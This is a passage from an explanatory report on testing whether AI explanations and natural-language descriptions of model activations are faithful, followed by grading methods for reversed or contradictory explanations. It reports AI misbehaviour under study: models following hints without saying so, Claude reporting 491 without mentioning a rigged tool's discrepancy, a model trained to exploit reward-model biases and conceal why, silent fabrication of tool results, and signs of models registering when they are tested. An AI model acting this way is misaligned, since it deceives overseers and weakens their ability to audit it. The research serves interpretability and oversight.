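With effects this large, the hint must have caused most of the wrong answers. Following it is not necessarily foolish, since a student might also believe a note that claims to give the correct answer. The bigger problem is that someone who reads only the explanation sees medical reasons for a wrong diagnosis, with no sign of where the answer came from. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but still followed it slightly more often than ChatGPT, so mentioning the hint did not protect against following it.

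Another influence, the position of the right answer in the prompt's examples, had almost no effect. Turpin and colleagues had found that models favoured a position if the right answer was always there, but when Afolabi and colleagues put it at B in every example, the models wrongly picked B at most 2% of the time. Newer models may resist this bias better, or the exam questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

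The researchers also tested individual steps of the explanations. Each step quoted evidence from the question, and they blacked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed in only about 10% of cases, which they take as a sign that the explanations often do not reflect how the models decided. But a question can contain several clues to the same diagnosis. For example, one question describes a baby with silver hair, repeated infections and unusual white blood cells. A doctor who couldn't see one of these clues might still reach the same diagnosis from the others.

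Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models, so more right answers became wrong than wrong answers became right. The paper also says that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT had started with 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so a large share of its wrong answers is still a small number. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the study the closest existing partial solution to testing faithfulness in medicine, but notes that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

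## Descriptions of a model's internal state that are right in theme and wrong in detail

A model's account of its own choice can leave out what caused the choice, so researchers also look for causes inside the model. As a language model reads a text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations hold information about what the model has read and what it may write next, but people can't read them directly. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method for translating activations into English. Its descriptions get the theme right more often than not, but most of their names, quotations and other details are false.

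### Rebuilding an activation from text

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it. In an NLA, the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one as follows:

1. They run the target model on a text and record the activation *h* of one token at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.
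2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*.
3. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the same model, reads only *z* and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(*z*).
4. The reconstructor learns to bring AR(*z*) closer to *h*. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer AR(*z*) comes, so it learns to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use.

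Both copies learn from the same error, the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ].

To make this easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ].

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and the NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

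Neither formula depends on whether *z* is true, or even on whether it is in English. The descriptions are in English because both copies first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a model would be thinking about at the end of each text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style. In some early runs without the preparatory training, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

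### True themes and false details

Some claims in a description are about the text the target model was reading, so anyone with the text can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and judge each one. For a text about Korean historical records, one description correctly gave the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but also referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

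The source text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details, such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text in some way. These descriptions have much the same weakness as explanation B on bond prices, because a reader who recognises the subject may trust the details too.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. But the pattern was noisy in individual texts, so a reader can't use it to decide which claims to believe.

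Repetition is a more practical guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers produced a description for each of a text's last ten tokens and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier ones. This may be partly because the descriptions get themes right more often than details, and a text's theme stays the same from token to token.

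The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the FVE rose. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common. An index that gave equal weight to unsupported claims and writing defects also rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

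Lek and colleagues also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. A judge model that saw only the descriptions still answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. In one example, the text identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description is right that the text gives someone's real name, but it gives that name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

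### Flipping one claim

A high reconstruction score might still be reassuring if false claims lowered it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether they do, using the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Like Baral's edits to legal sentences, the test changes one claim and leaves the rest of the text alone.

The score uses the cosine between the rebuilt activation ĥ and the original one. Let f be the average cosine when the two come from different texts, which is what chance would give. Then

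r = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f),

so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect reconstruction. For each claim, a judge model writes a version of the description in which that claim alone is false or different, and the test measures

Δr = r(original description) − r(description with one claim flipped).

The reconstruction depends on a claim if Δr exceeds a small threshold. The released NLA scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims passed a threshold of 0.05. At thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, 4.2% and 1.6% passed. These percentages measure the claims' influence on the score, not their truth, because a true claim can also make no difference to the reconstruction.

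Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test misses real dependence equally often, the true share would be about 2.1/0.28 = 7.5%. This correction is rough because the control added a topic to the description instead of flipping a claim. The test may also miss claims that a description repeats. If "rabbit" appears in five places, changing one leaves four for the reconstructor to use.

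The edits also need checking. One judge model changed more than the intended claim in about a third of cases, which made the score seem to depend on roughly seven times as many claims as it actually did. Dingeto therefore used another judge, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Larger changes to the descriptions show what the score does respond to:

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
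| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the gist. The last row alone cannot establish this, because hiding content words removes names as well as themes. The score also falls after shuffling, which shows that it depends on more than which concepts a description mentions, although the reconstructor may just process scrambled English poorly.

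Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read facts from activations, provide better evidence. After correction for guessing, they recovered the gist of a text about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6% of the time. Many of the details were apparently not in the activation, at least not in a form that a simple classifier could read. A verbalizer that has learned to write confident, detailed paragraphs will tend to invent the missing details.

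### Private codes

The reconstructor can also come to depend on false details. Dingeto showed this with small models trained on stories built from a template, so that every fact in them was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description put Mia at a market with a mirror, and its reconstruction score was 0.94. Replacing "Mia", the only correct detail of the three, lowered the score by 0.01. Replacing "market" lowered it by 0.10, and replacing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11.

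The reconstructor had learned to treat these false words as signals. Dingeto calls such wording a private code because it works only between a verbalizer and a reconstructor that trained together. All five standard training runs on the stories produced codes. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims that had affected the score still did.

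It is less clear how common private codes are in larger NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. If the descriptions had relied on a code that depended on exact wording, the FVE should have fallen much more. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found signs of private conventions in the released NLA for Google's Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

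### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that invented names are a symptom of a deeper problem with reconstruction. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, someone could replace the part about bad news with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score much. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness who doesn't know what a suspect did may still describe the person well enough for officers to pick them out.

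This argument shows that a high score does not guarantee a true description, though an error may still lower the score. Suppose a model is answering the bond question and a description ends with "the price rises" instead of "the price falls". The words about bonds and interest rates would probably be enough to reconstruct most of the activation. Whether the wrong last word lowers the score depends on how strongly the activation represents the direction of the price change and how much the reconstructor responds to it.

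Denamganaï also proves that descriptions can mislead a reader even when reconstruction is perfect. A verbalizer could always write "rises" for "falls" and "falls" for "rises", while its reconstructor swaps them back. The rebuilt activations and the score would be unchanged, but a person reading the descriptions would get every direction wrong. The score can't be used to detect this error because it is computed without an ordinary reader.

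Denamganaï cites a study in which researchers prepared an NLA with deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal NLA, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

To measure what readers can learn, Denamganaï used 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Judges then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the full conversation. Their gain is scaled so that 0 matches a baseline with the descriptions shuffled among conversations, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

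For Qwen, automated methods using the description or the activation identified which conversation an account was about with gains of 58% to 74%. When a judge model had to pick the true account from close false ones, its gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Its gain was 92% to 100% when it had the full conversation, so the task was easy with that information. The descriptions were good evidence of a conversation's topic but poor evidence of which account of it was correct. However, the false accounts introduced new content, so the experiment did not test reversed relations alone.

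Lek and colleagues came closer to testing reversals, with pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked a judge a question about one text in the pair and compared the probability of a correct answer when the judge saw that text's description with the probability when it saw the other's. Early in training, a correct answer went from typically two or three times as probable with the matching description to three to eleven times as probable (the logarithm of the ratio rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4). Descriptions therefore carry some information beyond their topic. But these figures average over twelve kinds of question, including sentiment and language, so they do not show how often the descriptions correctly identified the lender and borrower.

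### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, treating those themes as hypotheses and checking them by other means. They do not present reconstruction as proof that a description is true. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this.

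In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An NLA can evidently help researchers decide where to look even if it invents many details.

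Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the same advice, but its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators and other readers will take the descriptions as testimony. They also object that hypotheses are hardest to check by other means when people most want to use an NLA, such as when they suspect a model of hiding its goals.

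Šekrst and Geld's main example is whether a model believes that it is being tested. According to Anthropic, descriptions indicated such a belief on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The signal also tended to weaken when researchers made test prompts more realistic. They respond that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results. That is a reasonable objection to calling the state a belief, but the results still show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use.

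### Editing a description to change behaviour

Researchers can also test the descriptions by changing them and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts, though some of these lines were odd.

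A second edit reversed a relation but kept the topic. Opus 4.6's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activation had less effect.

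This is good evidence that the reconstructor can register direction, at least when the activation represents it strongly. Šekrst and Geld point out that the evidence came from the change in behaviour, and that a high reconstruction score would not have provided it. They are right, but the method is stronger than their argument alone might suggest, because the reconstructor makes such tests easy to set up. The reward example is fragile, however, because the original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

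### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The model put chocolate in recipes, for instance, and concealed why. An AI agent had to find the common motive behind its odd habits.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The NLA helped, but agents using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts. NLAs didn't help when agents could search only the early training data, because the agents soon found the planted documents that described the biases.

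*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports another favourable result. It tested verbalizers on twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Although the verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, their descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers could not have copied the word from the models' answers, but they might have inferred it from the hints.

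### Reducing false claims

Since the standard reward ignores truth, several researchers have tried to change it. Lek and colleagues start from a different weakness, which is that squared error can fail to reward useful information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but the average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

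2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. It is 2 both with and without "horizontal", so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing the word.

Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" settles the matter and lowers the error. The verbalizer's reward adds up this benefit over many levels of noise. On three open models, the results were:

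| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, standard NLA | Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Unsupported claims include those that the text contradicts. The questions are about properties of the text, such as its topic. Flow-NLA made fewer false claims without losing useful information, but well over half of its claims were still unsupported. Its reward does not measure truth either, so a better reward does not guarantee fewer invented claims.

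In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 500 rounds of normal training on Qwen3-8B with 50 rounds that also rewarded each description for accuracy, as scored by Claude Opus 4.8. This substantially raised the share of correct claims, with no clear loss on most other tests.

Applying the accuracy reward throughout training was less successful, because the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA wrongly linked it to Berkeley and to Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is correct but gives little more than the theme. Scoring accuracy alone would therefore favour descriptions that leave out details an auditor may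 need.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, adds a term to the model's training that keeps chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the story experiments, descriptions then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small general language model, 44% of the words that the NLA reported were in the text, up from 6%. A probe reading the activation was more reliable than the description. But RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and developers can't add it to a finished model without further training.

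### Tests based on real audits

Bazzani and Mossing also built tests that resemble an auditor's work. One checks whether descriptions reveal things that the target model can't report when asked, such as a book's period, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The properties in this test are broad features of a whole text, so they suit a method that is better at themes than at details.

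Another test checks whether the descriptions reveal silent fabrication. The researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. A judge then searched the descriptions for signs that the model represented the result as invented, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts. Results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs on this test.

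Descriptions sometimes became less useful for auditing as reconstruction improved. All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming the method used to answer a mathematics problem.

In the hardest test, a judge tried to work out the cause of an error from the NLA's description. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each right answer, then one with a square beside a wrong answer. To learn whether the square had caused a mistake, the researchers asked the last question again without it. Neither longer training nor their improved NLA raised the judge's accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and cite a study in which NLAs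 did not help to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Denamganaï's results suggest a different explanation, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In a similar test, a simple probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

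## Tests that hold the topic fixed and change the correctness

Suppose that a grader accepts every explanation that is on topic and rejects everything else. Its accuracy depends entirely on which explanations are in the test:

```
                         first test     second test
correct                  50 of 50       50 of 50
wrong and off topic      40 of 40       (none)
wrong and reversed        0 of 10        0 of 50
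accuracy                 90%            50%
```

The grader treats each kind of explanation the same way in both tests. Its accuracy is 1 minus the share of reversed explanations, so it scored 90% on the first test only because few of the explanations there were reversed.

Separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong explanations help, but the wrong explanations also need to be split by type of error. In the first test, the grader accepts 100% of the reversed explanations, and this is visible only when they are counted separately. Its overall rates, 100% for correct explanations and 20% for wrong ones, look like good discrimination.

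*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) shows how overall accuracy can hide the type of error in a real test. Exact matching against a reference rejected 48 of 115 correct answers but accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which checks whether one text contains the other, raised accuracy from 66% to 85% by rejecting only 19 correct answers, but it accepted 2 wrong ones. Averaging several runs of a judge model reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as always accepting reversals.

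### Minimal pairs with a paraphrase control

Explanations A and B, on bond prices, are a minimal pair, since they differ only in "falls" and "rises". If a grader gives B a lower score, it may have detected the reversal, or it may lower the score after any edit. A paraphrase of the same size can separate these possibilities:

1. Start with a correct explanation, such as A.
2. Reverse its meaning with as few changes as possible, here by replacing "falls" with "rises".
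3. Change the same number of words without changing the meaning, here by replacing "falls" with "drops".
4. Score all three texts, and subtract the paraphrase's drop in score from the reversal's drop.

A word-overlap score gives both edited copies 11/12, so the result is 0. A grader that detects the reversal should give a clearly positive average result over many explanations.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this control can matter. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not significant, so the 14.9% does not by itself show gender bias.

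The paraphrase should also change as much text as the edit does. A small Llama model changed its advice on whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases when the researchers reworded 5% of the text, and in 14% when they reworded 60%. They therefore matched the amount of changed text when they repeated an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than the paraphrase's, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller of two models.

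The results also show why repeating the original prompt is not enough. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit changed the model's answers more than random variation did, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase.

A control like this could be so strict that it hides real effects. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. The control is still somewhat conservative because a supposedly harmless paraphrase can shift the meaning. Many of the tests also used only 100 patient descriptions. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that gender had no effect.

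It also helps to measure the direction of the change. In another experiment, a model classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase. Counting only changed answers would have nearly hidden the effect. For the same reason, step 4 keeps the sign of the result, so a grader that prefers reversed explanations gets a negative score.

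LexFlip's legal sentences lack this control, and Baral wants the next version to include it. The test that flipped single claims in descriptions of a model's internal state also used minimal pairs. All these tests cover only the edits their designers thought of.

### Separate labels for contradictory and irrelevant answers

A teacher would respond differently to a student who writes that bond prices rise and one who writes about who issues bonds. Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012), in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, built this difference into a collection of students' answers to science questions. Each answer has one of five labels:

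- correct
- partially correct, if it contradicts nothing in the reference answer but leaves something out
- contradictory, if it contradicts any part of the reference
- irrelevant, if it is about the subject but does not answer the question
- non-domain, such as "I don't know"

In SciEntsBank, the part with answers from pupils in grades 3 to 6, annotators had broken each reference answer into facets. A facet is roughly two key terms and the relation between them. An answer that contradicts even one facet is labeled contradictory, so explanation B would get this label even though its first claim is true.

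To show that the task was hard, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words that each answer shared with the reference and the question. The other part of the collection comes from Beetle, a tutoring program on basic electricity, which had its own parser with handwritten rules. The percentages below, calculated from the published counts, show how often each method called an answer correct:

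| True label | Word overlap, SciEntsBank | Word overlap, Beetle | Beetle's parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58% | 75% | 53% |
| Contradictory | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Irrelevant | 33% | 23% | 0% |

On both sets of answers, the word-overlap classifier accepted contradictory answers more often than irrelevant ones. In SciEntsBank, it labelled 209 of the 526 contradictory answers correct and only 58 contradictory. Beetle's parser accepted far fewer contradictory answers, partly because it could not interpret 48% of those it received.

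Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues organised a 2013 competition based on the collection (*SemEval-2013 Task 7*, 2013). Teams could use five labels, three (correct, contradictory and incorrect) or two (correct and incorrect), according to SemEval's call for participation, *The Joint Student Response Analysis and RTE-8 Challenge*. With two labels, a reversed answer falls into the same class as an incomplete or irrelevant one, so the benefit of the design is lost. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tests seven language models on these answers with two labels, so its overall accuracy figures don't separately measure how the models treat contradictions.

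Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, kept all five labels. They had 17 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, grade the answers, and then estimated how hard each answer was to grade. In their statistical model, the probability that grader *i* gives answer *j* the right label is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ + u)),

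where θᵢ is the grader's ability, bⱼ is the answer's difficulty, and u allows a grader to be unusually good or bad at a particular question. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank answers, one of the better models chose the right label 16.6% of the time and another only 2.1%. These low figures are partly built in, because an answer counts as hard if the same models tended to get it wrong.

As difficulty rose, the models increasingly called contradictory answers "partially correct". Cong and colleagues suggest that models choose this middle label when they are unsure. This is a bad mistake for a tutoring program. Dzikovska and colleagues wanted the program to respond to "partially correct" answers by encouraging students to add what is missing, so a student who had written B would be told that the answer was right so far. Cong and colleagues propose judging separately whether an answer is on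 topic, makes correct claims, contradicts the reference and is complete.

These were small models, and stronger ones may do better. *MSQA* (2025), a materials science benchmark, found such a difference between two judges. GPT-4o-mini often accepted vague or irrelevant explanations and passed an answer that called a solid electrolyte an anode material. The larger GPT-4o caught that error.

### Separate judgements of usefulness and correctness

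Somebody who searches for whether to put ice on a burn and finds a page about ice hockey will probably search again. A page that wrongly recommends ice is more on topic and more dangerous. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, describe a test of search engines on such questions. It was part of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. The procedure was:

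1. The organisers used a credible source to decide whether each treatment helps.
2. Assessors judged whether a page was useful for answering the question, whether it supported or discouraged the treatment, and how credible it was. They were not to consult the organisers' decision.
3. The organisers counted a useful page as correct if it supported a helpful treatment or discouraged an unhelpful one, and as incorrect if it did the opposite.

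Usefulness here means more than topical relevance. TREC (2021) told assessors that a page about yoga is not automatically useful to someone asking whether yoga helps with asthma.

The organisers then ranked the possible combinations from 12 (very useful, correct and highly credible) to −3. A page that was not useful got 0, above every incorrect page. Incorrect pages with excellent credibility ranked lowest, presumably because readers are most likely to believe them.

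To score a search engine, the organisers used compatibility, a measure from Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*. It compares the engine's list, R, with an ideal list, I:

compatibility = (1 − p) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · |Iᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / i.

Iᵢ and Rᵢ are the first i pages of each list, and the sum runs over i = 1, 2, 3, … The number p, between 0 and 1, represents the searcher's patience, and a lower p gives more weight to the top of the list. The organisers calculated compatibility twice, once with an ideal list of helpful pages and once with a list of harmful pages, starting with the most harmful.

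Suppose that there is one helpful page and one harmful page, that p is 0.8, and that the engine puts the helpful page first and the harmful one second. Then

```
helpful = 0.2 × (1 + 0.8/2 + 0.8²/3 + …) ≈ 0.40
harmful = 0.2 × (0 + 0.8/2 + 0.8²/3 + …) ≈ 0.20
```

The helpful score is below 1 because the ideal list has only one page, and that page makes up a smaller share of the results as more of them are counted. The helpful score minus the harmful score is +0.20. If the engine swaps the two pages, the difference becomes −0.20, but a topical relevance score stays the same.

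The actual results included:

| Method | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Keyword search, reordered by a language model | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| Separate models for usefulness, support and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| Best method with human help | 0.298 | 0.040 |
| Classifier trained on Google results | 0.006 | 0.022 |

Keyword search slightly favoured harmful pages. Reordering its results with a language model brought up more helpful pages, but also slightly more harmful ones. The method with separate models had almost the same difference between the two scores (about 0.04), but mainly because it showed fewer harmful pages. The best method had an advantage because people had rewritten the questions to fit the organisers' decisions.

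The difference alone can mislead. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) points out that the last method's difference is close to zero because the method found hardly any pages of either kind. It scores better than keyword search on this measure (−0.016 against −0.022) despite having little practical use.

The design also doesn't account for a page's reasons, so a page that discourages ice because "cold traps poison in the skin" would count as correct. The judgements take a lot of time too, and assessors finished only 35 of the 50 questions.

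### Hiding the conclusion

Checking an answer against a key doesn't test whether the reasons support it. *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 2 7B picked the right option even though its reasoning contradicted it. To detect this, testers can delete the answer and every restatement of it, ask a reader to work out the answer from the remaining text, and compare the reader's answer with both the deleted answer and the correct one.

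The table of four failures includes this explanation: "Existing bonds now pay less than new ones, and buyers give less for a bond that pays less. Answer: the price rises." Without the last sentence, a reader will answer "falls", which doesn't match the deleted answer. If the second step says "buyers give *more* for a bond that pays less", the reader will answer "rises". That matches the deleted answer, so only comparing it with the right answer reveals the error. If two errors cancel out, the reader will reach the right answer and the test will miss both errors.

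Readers may also recover the answer without following the reasoning, either because they already know it or because the remaining text reveals it. For example, if testers delete "the price falls" but leave "owners therefore lose money", readers can still infer the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a correction for both problems. Their purpose was slightly different, since they measured how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The observer was T5, a language model, and it made three predictions for each explanation:

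1. It predicted the answer from the question and the explanation together.
2. It predicted the answer from the question alone. The explanation's gain is 1 if only the first prediction was right, −1 if only this one was, and 0 otherwise.
3. It predicted the answer from the explanation alone. If this prediction was right, the explanation counts as leaking.

The leakage-adjusted score is the average of two averages:

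LAS = ½ · (mean gain of leaking explanations + mean gain of non-leaking explanations).

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and have a mean gain of 0.30, while the other 10 don't leak it and have a mean gain of 0. The ordinary average is 0.27, but LAS is 0.15 because it weights the two groups equally.

By this definition, about 85% of human explanations for a set of common-sense questions leaked, as did about 97% of those for a set of sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a fault in itself. For example, "If you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" gives away the answer "exhaustion", but it also gives a reason for it. Every test that hides the conclusion has this problem, because a complete argument should lead the reader to its conclusion.

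The correction becomes unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If only 3 of 100 explanations do not leak, those three determine half the score, and changing the gain for one of them from 0 to 1 raises LAS by about 0.17. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage can overwhelm the averaging.

*RORA* (2024) describes two later approaches. REV, a score from 2023, compares an explanation with an empty one that only combines the question and answer into a statement, and counts only the information the explanation adds. RORA identifies the parts of an explanation that leak the answer and trains the evaluating model to disregard them.

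These corrections account for leakage but don't check whether the explanation is true. If a model answers "rises", a false argument about bond buyers may still help an observer predict that answer, and so earn a good score. A test of correctness has to compare the observer's prediction with the right answer.

### Explanations for both answers by the same author

A grader can do well by recognising good prose if the correct explanations in a test come from a textbook and the wrong ones from a weak language model. If 80% of the correct explanations are polished but only 20% of the wrong ones are, a grader that accepts polished text and rejects the rest will be right 80% of the time without following any of the reasoning.

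To prevent this, one author can write the strongest case for the right answer and for a wrong one, using the same length and format. Each judge then sees one of the two explanations, chosen at random, and decides whether its answer is correct. If both versions are equally polished, the accuracy of the grader in the example drops to 50%. The study in which GPT-4o generated arguments for right and wrong answers to common-sense questions used a similar design.

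Hase and colleagues used the idea to build a system rather than to test one. A model wrote an explanation for every possible answer, and a classifier then chose an answer given the explanations. The explanations' leakage-adjusted score was close to that of human explanations.

Mancoridis and Hitzig varied the quality of the reasons instead of the answer, by having models write right answers with either sound or wrong reasons. The published scores imply that the models later accepted 83% of the sound explanations and 21% of the flawed ones. But a model that judges its own writing can repeat its own misconceptions, so an outside check on the explanations is still necessary.

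Some authors will argue less skilfully for an answer they know is wrong, which gives judges a clue unrelated to the reasoning. Testers can partly check for this by blanking out the words that state the direction, such as "falls" and "rises", and asking judges which explanation supports the right answer. If judges still do better than chance, something else in the text is helping them. It could be a legitimate clue, such as a better fact, so testers have to read the explanations to find out.

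### Checking each step

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out both twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the answer is 1/2. Grading only the answer to the first problem would miss the bad method, so a grader has to check each step, either against a worked solution or by asking whether it follows from the steps before it.

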